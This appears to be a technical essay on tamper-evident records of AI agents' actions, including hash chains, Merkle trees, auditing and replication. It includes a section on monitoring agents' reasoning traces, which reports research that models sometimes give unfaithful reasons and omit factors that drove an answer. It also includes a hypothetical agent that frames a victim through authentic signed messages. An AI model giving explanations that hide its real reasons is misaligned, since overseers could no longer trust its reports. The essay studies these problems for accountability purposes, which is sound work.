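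Du and Chen describe a subtler falsehood, in which every entry is authentic and each party signs its own messages. A dishonest agent privately decides to issue a harmful command if, and only if, a message from its chosen victim is present, and to cite that message. The record then truthfully shows that the harm would not have happened without the victim's message. They conclude that no record can prevent this kind of framing, so their system separates causing harm from being to blame for it. It finds an agent culpable only if that agent's own signed conduct breached a previously registered duty.

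### Four partial remedies

A mandatory gateway is a program that every call from the agent to the outside world must pass through. The gateway holds the passwords, so the agent cannot reach the bank without it, and it writes an entry before forwarding each call. This would have stopped the agent's script, provided no other copy of the password existed and the network blocked every other route.

A gateway records less of what an agent does when the agent's tools are broad. If it forwards a request to run a script, it records one command, even though the script may read a hundred files and delete ten. The operator can give the agent narrower tools, such as one that only pays claims, but this makes the agent somewhat less flexible. The operator must also decide whether the agent should stop when the recorder fails, because an agent that continues will act without a record when something has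 already gone wrong.

The larger limitation is that the operator runs the gateway. The gateway restrains the agent, but an insurer that wants to make an unrecorded payment can set up a route that bypasses it.

Sequence numbers expose entries that an operator deletes, but not actions that never received a number. They also fail if the deleted entry was the last one, unless someone outside has already seen its number.

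Sharif's draft adds a record at the end of each session that should state how many records the session contained. Because sessions sometimes end in a crash, the draft also has to accept sessions without a proper ending, and it calls for a recovery record to document the gap. An operator can therefore delete the last few entries and claim that the machine crashed. A single crash doesn't prove tampering, but an auditor might reasonably be suspicious if an operator's machines tend to crash during large payments.

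Receipts from the other party are stronger because the operator does not control them. Du and Chen's design records delivery receipts alongside the signed messages and their citations. If the insurer deletes A4, the bank's entry C1 still cites it, so the auditor lists A4 as missing and names the insurer as its author.

Du and Chen work out what such a deletion does to the verdict. They grade responsibility as

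ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is a minimal set of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the test holds fixed. An agent takes the highest grade that any of its messages earns. An instruction that was enough by itself to make the difference scores 1. If two instructions would each have caused the harm without the other, both score ½.

Suppose the insurer scores 1 because of A4. After the deletion, the auditor can no longer prove the insurer's part, so the lower end of the score may fall to 0, but the upper end stays at 1. The insurer has replaced a finding against it with an open question about its part. The forum may still treat that question leniently, which the mathematics cannot prevent.

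Receipts cover only an agent's dealings with other parties. If the insurer's agent overwrites its own notes on a claim, no other firm has a receipt for the change. Two firms can also keep their communications out of the ledger by agreeing to use an unrecorded channel.

Attested hardware lets outsiders check whether the operator has altered the gateway. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's administrator. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. If that hash matches the hash of a published version of the gateway, an outsider can conclude that the insurer ran that version.

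Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this as future work. They expect it to make the recorder structurally harder to bypass, whereas an ordinary gateway only forbids bypassing it. They list a stolen attestation key and channels outside the protected area as remaining risks. Kamimura's framework leaves attestation optional, but its claim to provable completeness would need something similar to cover actions that the recorder never saw.

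Attestation proves which gateway ran, but not that every payment went through it. The bank, as the counterparty, could ensure this by refusing any instruction that lacked a signature from a key held only inside the insurer's attested gateway. Every payment the insurer made through this account would then have to go through the gateway, which would write an entry each time. This would make the record of payments nearly complete, because each payment needs the bank's cooperation. It would not cover the notes that the agent overwrites on the insurer's own disk.

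### Whether to record the model's reasoning

The Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasons, which many people would look for first. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. For the payment, the trace might include a sentence that a regulator would very much like to have, such as "the estimate is high for this type of damage, but the policy covers it".

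Guidance from an international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that developers log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude reasoning traces from the record because traces vary between model providers and versions, which makes them too unstable to rely on. They also cite privacy and intellectual property problems, and the possibility that providers' contracts forbid customers to log traces.

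Sharif's draft takes a middle course by including an optional hash of the reasoning. The hash can later show that a trace is the original, but only if somebody kept the trace. The hash alone shows nothing about the reasoning. In the draft's example of a payment, the reasoning hash begins 6b86b273, as does the hash of the text "1", so it is evidently a placeholder. A program that checked only the chain would still accept it.

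None of these positions settles how much a trace is worth as evidence. A trace is faithful if the steps it sets out actually produced the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into how they reason. It calls unfaithfulness the most important limitation of the method and cites results from 2023 in which models often gave false reasons for their answers.

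Nobody can yet read a model's internal process well enough to compare it directly with its written reasoning, so researchers look for inconsistencies in behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several kinds. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether repair X costs more than repair Y and when asked whether Y costs more than X. If it gives a different line of argument each time, the arguments probably did not produce the answers. Another sign is a model that changes its answer to follow a hint in the question and then constructs reasons for the new answer. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

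Another kind of test alters the reasoning trace itself. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers working on Claude models cut the trace short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the trace, the trace probably did not produce it. *Lie to Me* also reports that three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one set of test questions and one type of hint, which exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the agents firms now use.

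*Lie to Me* reviews two further findings that affect what to log. The private draft a model writes before answering may be more faithful than the explanation it shows the user. If so, the text most worth recording may be the text that a provider's contract forbids the operator to keep. A trace can also look faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out a factor that mattered, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

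A forum should therefore give more weight to what a trace contains than to what it omits. If the insurer's agent wrote that the estimate looked ten times too high and then paid it anyway, the insurer has much to explain, whatever else happened inside the model. If the size of the estimate never appears in the trace, that is weak evidence that the size played no part. Recording traces thus seems worthwhile where contracts and privacy law allow it, provided the entry presents them as what the model wrote and not as why it acted.

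Investigators can also find out what drove a decision by running it again with something changed. For every cause they report, Du and Chen remove the suspect message, replay the incident and check whether the harm disappears. The insurer could give the agent the €2,400 estimate and see what it pays, then perhaps try €24,000 without the repair network's name attached.

To replay a decision exactly, Du and Chen need the same model weights, a fixed random seed and a server that handles one replay at a time, because processing several requests together changes the order of the arithmetic and occasionally the output. If the insurer used a commercial model over the internet, they could only repeat the run many times and report a confidence interval. In either case, the investigator needs the original estimate, not just its hash, because nobody can rerun the agent on a hash.

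## How a log proves that its past is unchanged

The insurer's segment in the example has four entries, A1 to A4. To link them in a hash chain, the recorder hashes A1 to get h1, then joins h1 to the text of A2 and hashes the two together to get h2. It continues in the same way to the end:

- h1 = H(A1)
- h2 = H(h1 ‖ A2)
- h3 = H(h2 ‖ A3)
- h4 = H(h3 ‖ A4)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. The recorder stores each hash beside its entry. The last hash, h4, is the head of the log, and it depends on every character of all four entries.

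Suppose that after the dispute begins, someone at the insurer changes A2 to say that the agent asked for a "binding estimate", which would shift some of the blame to the repair network. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the right h1, but the new A2 produces a hash that doesn't match the stored h2, so the check fails at the second entry. The insurer can replace the stored h2 with the new hash, but each such replacement moves the failure to the next entry. The check now fails at A3, because the recorder computed the stored h3 from the old h2.

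| What the insurer rewrites | Where the auditor's check first fails |
|---|---|
| A2 | A2 |
| A2 and h2 | A3 |
| A2, h2 and h3 | A4 |
| A2, h2, h3 and h4 | Nowhere |

The last row describes replacing the entire log, which Microsoft's engineers concede their toolkit's hash chain cannot detect. This is easy because a computer can rehash even a long log quickly.

The insurer could also delete A4 and h4. The three remaining entries would pass every check, because nothing in them refers to A4. In this dispute A4 is the instruction to pay, so the insurer might well prefer deleting it to editing any other entry.

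Both tricks fail if someone outside the insurer already holds h4 and knows that it belongs to a log of four entries. The hash function makes it infeasible for the insurer to find different entries that produce the same h4, and the outsider would see that a log of three entries is missing one. The outsider needs to store only the 32-byte hash and the log's length. The insurer should also sign the head, since otherwise it could claim that the repair network had invented h4.

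If the insurer sends out a head every midnight, it can still rewrite Tuesday's entries until Tuesday midnight without contradicting anything that outsiders hold.

### Destroying the key after each entry

Some machines cannot send out a head very often. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey considered devices such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank's computer. They wanted to ensure that an intruder who took over the device could not alter earlier entries without detection, even if no copy had left the device. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

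Their method uses a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the same key can produce or check the tag. The device and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key, k1. For each entry, the recorder then does the following:

1. It computes the next hash in the chain, much as above.
2. It computes a MAC of that hash with the current key and stores it with the entry.
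3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the old key.

Anyone with k1 can compute k2, k3 and so on, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function. If an intruder breaks in just after the recorder has finished with A3, the only key on the machine is k4. To change A2, the intruder has to replace h2 and h3, and the new hashes need MACs under k2 and k3. The trusted machine kept k1, so it can recompute every key and find the bad MACs.

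The method works only if the machine erases each key. The newest entry is also unprotected if an intruder breaks in before the last step.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the method cannot stop an intruder from writing false entries after a break-in. A careful intruder might behave normally for hours and then log a fake attack, so that investigators get the time of the break-in wrong. The trusted machine can also detect a deletion only when the logging machine next contacts it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

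In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. The first is that an intruder can still delete the newest entries, which are likely to show the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey's design prevents this for finished logs by having the recorder write a final entry and destroy the last key. But an agent's log may stay open for months, and until it closes, the trusted machine can't determine how many entries it should contain.

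The other weakness affects a reviewer who reads the log before the trusted machine has a full copy. The reviewer checks the hash chain and sends only the last hash and its MAC to the trusted machine. An intruder with k4 can therefore alter A2, recompute the chain and write an A4 with a valid MAC. The trusted machine approves that MAC, so the reviewer accepts the altered A2. The trusted machine discovers the invalid MACs on A2 and A3 only when it receives the whole log and checks every entry.

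Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to fold each new tag into a single running tag and erase the separate ones. To cut off the last ten entries undetected, an intruder would need the running tag as it stood ten entries ago, which the machine no longer has. However, a failed check shows only that something changed, not where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that recovers some of that detail by saving a copy of the running tag from time to time. Nitro encrypts the copies because an intruder who could read them could restore an old one and delete every entry after it.

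Many operating systems put events in a queue and log them a moment later, so an intruder who gains administrator rights quickly enough can edit the queue before its entries are tagged. Nitro avoids this by tagging each event immediately, inside the core of the operating system.

Speed matters because an overloaded logger drops entries. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, depending on the task, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. But those tests recorded low-level system events under the heaviest load the researchers could arrange, and a recorder that writes one entry per tool call carries a much lighter load.

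Forward integrity protects a log against intruders but does little against its operator. The insurer could copy k1 before writing A1 and later rewrite the whole segment with valid tags. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey himself warned that such logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes the entries. The trusted machine can forge entries too, because a key that checks a MAC can also make one. Later designs prevent this by using digital signatures, but the insurer could still forge entries by keeping its first private key.

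### The history tree

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the operator may be dishonest from the first entry, so outsiders have to check the log continually. This is slow with a hash chain. To confirm that A2 belongs to a log of 80 million entries, a reader who holds only the latest head has to process every entry after A2.

Crosby and Wallach replace the chain with a Merkle tree. The hashes of the entries are at the bottom, and each hash above them is the hash of the two below it. Their version, the history tree, grows as entries arrive, and the operator can compute any earlier head from it. Suppose the insurer's segment has grown to eight entries. In the diagram, N3 is the hash of entry A3, N3–4 is the hash of N3 and N4 together, and N1–8 is the head.

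```
                N1–8
            /          \
      N1–4                N5–8
     /    \              /    \
 N1–2      N3–4      N5–6      N7–8
 /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
N1   N2   N3   N4   N5   N6   N7   N8
```

The exact hashing rules come from *RFC 9162* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which specifies public logs of website certificates and uses essentially the same tree. The program adds a byte with the value 0 before hashing an entry and a byte with the value 1 before hashing a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a cheat could present the two hashes that make up N3–4 as the text of an entry and get a valid proof for an entry that the recorder never wrote.

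Suppose the repair network holds the head N1–8 and asks for an inclusion proof that the insurer's A3 is the third entry. The insurer sends A3 and three hashes.

| The repair network has | The insurer supplies | The repair network computes |
|---|---|---|
| N3, by hashing A3 | N4 | N3–4 |
| N3–4 | N1–2 | N1–4 |
| N1–4 | N5–8 | N1–8 |

If the result equals the head that the repair network already holds, A3 is in the log. If the insurer had altered A3, it would have to find other hashes that still led to N1–8, which is infeasible for the same reason as before. The proof gives the repair network only three hashes, and no other customer's claim.

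Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, and one of 80 million needs 27.

### From an old head to a new one

An inclusion proof applies to a single head. The insurer could sign one head today and another next week for two logs that differ at A3, and provide valid inclusion proofs for both. A consistency proof between the two heads rules this out.

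Suppose the repair network saved the head, N1–4, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries, and the insurer has published the new head, N1–8. To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the insurer sends one hash, N5–8. The repair network joins N1–4 and N5–8, hashes them together and compares the resulting hash with N1–8. If the two match, the new head was computed from the old one, so the first four entries are unchanged. The repair network can then discard N1–4 and keep N1–8 for the next check.

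This case needs unusually few hashes because four is a power of two, so the old head is also a node in the new tree. If the repair network had saved its head at length three, that head would be the hash of N1–2 and N3 together, which is not in the diagram. The insurer would then send four hashes: N3, N4, N1–2 and N5–8. The repair network would combine N1–2 with N3 to rebuild its old head, then combine N3 with N4 and work upwards to the new one. Because both calculations use the same N1–2 and N3, both heads must cover the same first three entries. Under RFC 9162, the maximum number of hashes in a consistency proof is the base-2 logarithm of the log's length, rounded up, plus one, which is four for eight entries.

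The same comparison exposes deletion. If the insurer removed A8 after publishing N1–8, it could not produce a later head consistent with N1–8.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree for searches. Suppose that each entry is labelled with the amount paid, each node above is labelled with the larger of the two amounts below it, and the hashes cover these labels. If an auditor asks for all payments over €10,000 and N5–8 is labelled €3,000, the insurer can leave that branch closed, and the auditor knows that it contains no such payment. An insurer could hide a €24,000 payment from the search by labelling it €240, so auditors still need to open some entries and compare them with their labels. The operator also has to choose what information the labels will hold when it starts the log.

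The labels also let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted 98% of the entries and could discard about 95% of the tree.

### What it cost in 2009 and what it costs now

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 4 million events that 13 servers in their university department had logged over 106 hours. They replayed the events 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof for an event chosen at random took about 3 KB. With a hash chain, the reader would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB.

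The 3 KB is several times the size of 27 hashes alone because each hash in the prototype came with search labels of the same size, and each proof also contained the path to the newest entry.

The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one core of a desktop processor. Signing the heads took 83% of the computing time, and moving the signing elsewhere would have raised the rate to 10,500 events a second. The operator could instead sign one head for every 16 entries, which Crosby and Wallach estimated would allow about 17,000 events a second. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk.

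These figures are dated. The prototype used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit signatures, and Crosby and Wallach already recommended stronger versions of both when they presented it.

Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* announces a free library for building such logs that can add more than 10,000 entries a second on an ordinary file system. One operator reports 18,000. Most of the difference from 2009 probably comes from hardware and batching. According to Tessera's performance notes, the log needed up to seven processor cores and fast solid-state storage to sustain 10,000 a second, and an entry took about three seconds on average to join the tree. The notes also report over 1,500 a second on one of Google's free virtual machines, which is perhaps more relevant to a small firm.

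Few operators of agents would come near these limits. A company whose agents made a million tool calls a day would write about 12 entries a second. Performance is therefore a poor reason to choose a hash chain over a tree. A chain is simpler to program, though, and works well enough where every auditor receives every entry anyway.

### A log that nobody audits

These proofs detect tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the operator knows nobody will ever check a particular head, it can change the entries under that head, and the log is then by definition not tamper-evident. Suppose the insurer signs the head N1–4 and sends it to a customer who deletes the email. If nobody else holds a head from that period, the insurer can rewrite A3, build a new tree on the altered entry and sign new heads from then on. Every later proof will be valid, and nobody will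 be able to show that N1–4 ever existed.

They require every head to have some chance of an audit. Auditors can check a random sample, provided the operator can't predict which heads they will choose. Sampling works less well the sooner the operator tampers with an entry. Suppose that auditors keep one head in ten, at random, and later demand consistency proofs from it. If the insurer alters A3 when only one head covers it, the change has a 90% chance of going undetected. If 50 heads already cover A3, the alteration contradicts all of them, and the chance that the auditors kept none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Sampling therefore protects an entry well only once many heads cover it, so an operator has the best chance of hiding its agent's expensive mistake if it notices the mistake within minutes.

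Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Whoever submits an entry must immediately pass the resulting head to auditors, so that the submitter cannot later help the operator rewrite the entry. At least one honest auditor must check each head. The auditors also need to compare heads with one another, because an operator that forks the log can show them different versions, each with valid proofs.

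The assumption is weaker than trusting the operator, but it still requires somebody to run the checks. Crosby and Wallach suggest that accounting firms could run automatic audits of their clients' logs, or that organisations sharing a log could each check their own entries and occasionally exchange heads. Auditing needs few resources, since an auditor has to keep only the latest head it has verified, and even Crosby and Wallach's 2009 machine could check 9,000 proofs a second once it had read them in. It may be harder to find someone with a reason to run the checks, partly because an accounting firm depends on its client for fees.

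In the insurance case, the other two firms have a reason to store the insurer's log heads. Schneier and Kelsey described a way for machines that don't trust each other to exchange the heads of their logs and record what they receive. The insurer's agent could attach its current head to every request it sends, and the repair network and the bank could store those heads in their own segments. The head sent with the estimate request would fix A1, and the head sent to the bank with the payment instruction would fix A2 and A3 as well. The insurer would then need the bank's help to rewrite A3 unnoticed, and the bank would have little reason to help while the insurer was blaming it for the payment.

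## How ledger segments are copied and kept in step

The proofs that protect a log cover one segment at a time. The insurance case has three segments, and somebody has to read at least two of them to notice that an estimate of €2,400 became €24,000. Suppose each firm keeps a replica containing its own segment and copies of the other two. After every new entry, the replicas differ until the entry has been copied to all of them, so an investigator who finds a difference has to know whether it is only a copying delay or a sign of a problem.

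### One agreed order or separate segments

The firms could avoid most differences by agreeing on a single order for all their entries. They would run a consensus algorithm, which lets several computers settle on the same value even if some of them fail. A majority of the firms would have to accept A4 as the next entry in a common log before the insurer's recorder could treat it as written. Alternatively, each firm could write its own segment without the others' approval and send out copies afterwards.

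Consensus produces what Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2024), in *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels*, call a serial order, in which every write comes either before or after every other. They point out that the system can then never acknowledge one client's write independently of the others. The resulting wait is usually tolerable for an AI agent, because a message between continents and its reply take a fraction of a second, while the agent's model may take several seconds to decide what to do.

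A network split, in which some sites cannot reach others, is more serious. Under the CAP theorem, summarised by Viotti and Vukolić (2015) in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, a storage system must either refuse some requests during a split or give up linearisability, the guarantee that each write appears to take effect at a single instant.

With three firms, a majority is two. If the insurer loses its connection, the bank and the repair network can still add entries, but the insurer cannot. If all three lose contact with one another, none of them can. *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (Parker, Popek and colleagues, 1983) describes this weakness of voting schemes. Whenever the insurer cannot add an entry, its agent must stop work or act without a record.

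A firm that writes its own segment can keep recording through any network split. Parker and colleagues also discuss a scheme in which each file has a token, and only sites that can reach the token may change the file. The token may get lost, or a split may leave it in a rarely used part of the network. Separate segments work like tokens that never move. Only the insurer writes to segment A, so it never has to get permission from another site.

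| | One agreed order | Separate segments |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an entry counts as written | A round trip to a majority of the firms | A write to the firm's own disk |
| Delay before other firms can read it | Little more than that | Until the next copy arrives |
| During a network split | Only a side with a majority can write | Every firm can write, but the copies fall behind |
| What an investigator can say about order | Any two entries have an order, though not always the order of events | Entries in one segment have an order, and entries in different segments have one only if something links them |

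The common log lists entries in the order the firms accepted them, which may differ from the order in which the events happened. Suppose the repair network's agent sends its estimate and its recorder then submits B1, the entry for the sending. If the insurer's recorder is quicker, the log will list A3, the entry for the receipt of the estimate, before B1.

With separate segments, one auditor may receive B1 before A3 and another may receive A3 first, and both copies are sound. Every reader sees each writer's entries in the order that writer made them, but readers may see entries from different writers interleaved in different orders. Viotti and Vukolić describe this guarantee as PRAM consistency.

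Separate segments cannot stop two firms from acting on the same outdated fact. Suppose the insurer and the repair network agree that one of them will send the driver €100 for the inconvenience. During a split, each agent checks its replica, finds no payment by the other firm and pays. When the connection returns, the replicas merge and no conflict is detected, because each firm wrote only to its own segment, but the driver has been paid twice. Parker and colleagues acknowledge an abstract version of this problem, in which two programs read the same two files and each changes a different one. A single agreed order of entries would have prevented the double payment if each agent had to record its payment before making it.

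For a ledger that only records decisions, this is a modest loss, since the merged segments show the duplicate afterwards. Even a ledger that moves money may not need a global order. Heisch (2024) explains in *Delta-GOC-Ledger*, a thesis on a ledger for small community currencies, that ordering each account's transactions separately is enough to stop people spending the same money twice. Heisch assumes that each account's transactions form one sequence, and leaves participants who break that rule to future research.

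Some designs mix the two methods. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) is a framework for agents that belong to different organisations, such as hospitals that share patient records. The agents use consensus for a small number of agreements, which rarely change, and pass the far more numerous policy statements to one another as needed. Esterhuyse and colleagues reject a single ledger that every agent replicates, partly because a policy can itself be sensitive. For example, a rule that someone must prove a named patient's consent reveals something about the patient. They also doubt that all agents could keep up with every change. The three firms could similarly use consensus to decide who belongs to the ledger and keep the entries in separate segments.

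Firms can also use an outside record to establish the order of their entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a layer of evidence anchored on a blockchain to help organisations assess the order of critical steps when agents communicate, delegate and ask for approval. The precision of that order depends on how often the firms publish. If each firm published one hash every ten minutes, the blockchain could not show which of two firms' entries came first within the same ten minutes.

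### Comparing two replicas

When two replicas connect, each has to determine which entries the other lacks, preferably without sending the whole ledger. They can do this by exchanging version vectors. A version vector lists the number of the last entry that a replica holds in each segment.

Parker and colleagues developed version vectors for LOCUS, an operating system at UCLA that kept copies of a file on several machines. Their vector counted how often each site had changed the file. According to *Who invented vector clocks?*, a short history of this family of ideas, their paper seems to have introduced the term, although several other researchers came up with similar devices independently in the early and middle 1980s. The history quotes a 1986 paper by Barbara Liskov and Rivka Ladin that gives the same rule for comparing two vectors and a nearly identical one for merging them. Applied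 to a ledger, with V[s] for the number that vector V gives for segment s, the rules are:

- V ≤ W if V[s] ≤ W[s] for every segment s
- merge(V, W)[s] = the larger of V[s] and W[s], for every segment s

If V ≤ W and V ≠ W, the replica with W is ahead and the replica with V only has to catch up. If neither V ≤ W nor W ≤ V, each replica holds something the other lacks.

Suppose the segments have grown as the dispute dragged on. The insurer's replica now holds A7, B4, C2, and the repair network's holds A5, B6, C2. The insurer is ahead on its own segment and behind on the repair network's, so neither replica is ahead overall. Comparing the vectors shows which entries each replica needs to send the other.

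| Step | Insurer's replica | Repair network's replica |
|---|---|---|
| They exchange vectors | A7, B4, C2 | A5, B6, C2 |
| The insurer sends A6 and A7 | A7, B4, C2 | A7, B6, C2 |
| The repair network sends B5 and B6 | A7, B6, C2 | A7, B6, C2 |

The final vector is the merge of the two starting vectors, but a replica must not adopt it until the entries arrive. If the insurer's replica raised its number for segment B to 6 right after exchanging vectors, and the connection then failed, its vector would count two entries that the replica does not hold, and no other replica would send them.

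When two copies of a file have vectors and neither is ahead of the other, Parker and colleagues call this a conflict. Two people have changed different copies, and somebody may have to decide what the file should now contain. The site that settles the conflict takes the larger numbers from the two vectors, then adds one to its own number because the reconciled file is a new version. A ledger can skip adding one, since merging adds no entry. Ledger segments resemble the mailboxes in LOCUS, which the system could usually merge by itself. It kept the messages from both copies and removed those the user had deleted, whereas nobody deletes anything from a segment.

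Taking the larger number gives the same result no matter how often or in what order the replicas do it. Heisch relies on this property so that its ledger still reaches a common state when the network loses, repeats or reorders messages. Heisch also lets entries travel indirectly, so if the insurer is unreachable, the bank can fetch A6 and A7 from the repair network and check the insurer's hashes and signatures itself.

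Vectors grow with the number of writers. Liskov and Ladin had three to seven replicas in mind. At 16 bytes per segment, a ledger with a thousand segments would need vectors of about 16 KB. That is small enough to send every few seconds, although replicas in such a large ledger would probably send only the numbers that had changed.

### Gaps and reused numbers

A single number can describe a replica's copy of a segment only if the copy has no gaps. Suppose A6 gets lost on its way to the repair network but A7 arrives. If the repair network's replica then reports A7, the insurer's replica will treat A6 as received and never resend it. The repair network's replica must therefore keep reporting A5, set A7 aside and request A6 again at the next sync.

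Viotti and Vukolić list a matching rule, called monotonic writes, among the standard guarantees. A replica carries out a write only after carrying out all earlier writes from the same session. A ledger has a second reason for the rule, because the program that checks a hash chain needs A6 before it can check A7. Until A6 arrives, a replica can still show A7 to an auditor, with a note that it has not yet verified the entry.

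The rule prevents a firm from hiding an entry's existence from its partners. If A6 concerns an unrelated customer, the insurer must still include at least its number and hash in the copies it sends.

Version vectors also depend on a stable set of writers. Parker and colleagues let a site add a copy of a file during a split and lengthen the vector to include it. Ramarao (1987) objected in *Comments on "Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems"* that sites cannot maintain version vectors if arbitrary reconfigurations can follow a split.

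Single-writer segments avoid part of the difficulty because the vector lists only writers, so an auditor can set up a new replica without adding to anyone's vector. Adding writers is harder. The two sides of a split could each admit a different firm and name its segment D, which would leave the merged ledger with two segments of the same name. Using each firm's public key as the name of its segment would prevent this.

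A restored backup is more dangerous. Suppose the insurer's recorder crashes during a split, and an engineer restores it from a backup that ends at A5. The recorder then writes a new A6, while the other firms still hold the original A6 and A7. There are now two different entries called A6. When the network recovers, the vectors show the insurer at A6 and the others at A7, so the insurer's replica appears to be just one entry behind. Comparing the vectors alone can't detect the conflict, but checking the hashes would, because the hash stored in the original A7 doesn't match the new A6.

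The firms can reduce this risk by requiring a restored recorder to start a new segment and by admitting new segments only through a list they all approve, perhaps by consensus. These rules work by banning the troublesome reconfigurations, so they do not refute Ramarao's objection. They also prevent a new writer from joining while a split keeps the firms from agreeing on the list.

### A time limit on copying

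Version vectors show what data a replica is missing but not when it will arrive. Many replicated systems guarantee only eventual consistency, which means that the copies become identical at some point after writes stop. An auditor who finds B6 missing from the bank's replica learns little from this guarantee, because it sets no limit on the delay.

Delta consistency requires an entry written at time t to be visible on every replica by t + Δ, where Δ is a fixed delay. Viotti and Vukolić believe the first formal version came from Aman Singla, Umakishore Ramachandran and Jessica Hodgins, who presented it in June 1997 as part of Beehive, a project that let a cluster of workstations share memory. Georgia Tech's *The Beehive Cluster System* lists virtual environments, interactive speech and web servers among the intended uses. Such programs can often use slightly old data, provided there is a limit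 on its age.

Singla and colleagues' definition also requires all readers to see one writer's changes to an object in the same order, but it doesn't require any order between changes by different writers. It therefore suits single-writer segments well, since each already has its own order.

To work out Δ for the three firms, suppose that the insurer has no direct connection to the bank, so its entries travel through the repair network. Each site starts a sync with the next one every 10 seconds, and a transfer takes at most 1 second, including checks and storage. The slowest case looks like this:

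| Seconds since the insurer wrote A8 | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The insurer writes A8 just after a sync has started without it |
| 10 | The insurer's next sync with the repair network starts |
| 11 | A8 reaches the repair network, just too late for that site's sync with the bank |
| 21 | The repair network's next sync with the bank starts |
| 22 | A8 reaches the bank |

In general, with h hops, p seconds between the starts of successive syncs and at most x seconds for a transfer,

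Δ = h × (p + x)

which gives 2 × (10 + 1) = 22 seconds. Most entries arrive sooner. If entries fall at random points between syncs, the average wait is 5 seconds per hop and the average total is 12 seconds.

The bound is easy to get wrong. If the software waits 10 seconds after each transfer ends before starting the next, the syncs start up to 11 seconds apart and the bound rises to 24 seconds. One failed sync, retried at the next opportunity, adds another 10 seconds. The delay is also measured from when the recorder writes the entry, not when the agent acts, so the true delay is longer if the recorder waits for a slow tool to reply before writing.

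If the copying delay has a known bound, a firm can check a decision before it takes effect. The bank could hold any payment above €10,000 for 22 seconds after the insurer's instruction arrives. If the recorders write each entry before the agents send the matching message, everything that led to the instruction was already in the segments when the insurer sent it. After 22 seconds the bank's replica would hold both B1 and A3, and a simple program could detect that their figures differ. The bank would need permission to read both entries, and somebody would have to decide what it should do about a mismatch.

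The word "delta" has a second meaning in this field. Heisch's title uses it for the changed parts of a ledger, which are sent in place of the whole state. This saves bandwidth but does not guarantee anything about timing, since a system could send only the missing entries once a week or the entire ledger every second.

Saving data this way takes some work in Heisch's ledger, because its state consists of counters that change. Using simulated token payments, Heisch compared two versions of the ledger built on Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Git's own compression and reuse of data already made messages 24% smaller on average than a naive method, and sending deltas cut the size of incremental updates by a further 10% to 30%. The method is simpler for a decision ledger because past entries never change, so the delta is just the missing entries. The transfer of A6, A7, B5 and B6 sends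 deltas in this sense, however long it takes.

### When the network splits

The 22-second bound holds only while the network works. If a cable fault cuts off the insurer from noon until one o'clock, an entry it writes a few seconds after noon won't reach the bank until after one o'clock, and syncing more often would not help. The copies fall behind during the outage, but the segments remain correct.

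During the fault, the bank's replica receives nothing from segment A after A7. Without further information, the bank cannot tell whether the insurer's agents have done nothing since then or have done a great deal that it cannot see.

Heartbeats distinguish the two cases. A heartbeat is a short message that the insurer's recorder signs at regular intervals, say every 10 seconds, even if nothing has happened. It contains the segment's name, the number and hash of the last entry, and the time. Viotti and Vukolić describe a 2010 version of bounded delay that uses periodic messages, called beacons, in much the same way, so that each process can keep up with the others or detect that it may have missed an update.

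| Insurer's newest heartbeat at the bank | Bank's copy ends at | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Recent, gives A7 as the last entry | A7 | The insurer recorded nothing more up to the time of the heartbeat |
| Recent, gives A9 as the last entry | A7 | A8 and A9 exist, and the bank lacks them |
| Old, gives A7 as the last entry | A7 | The copy was complete at that time, but later entries may exist |

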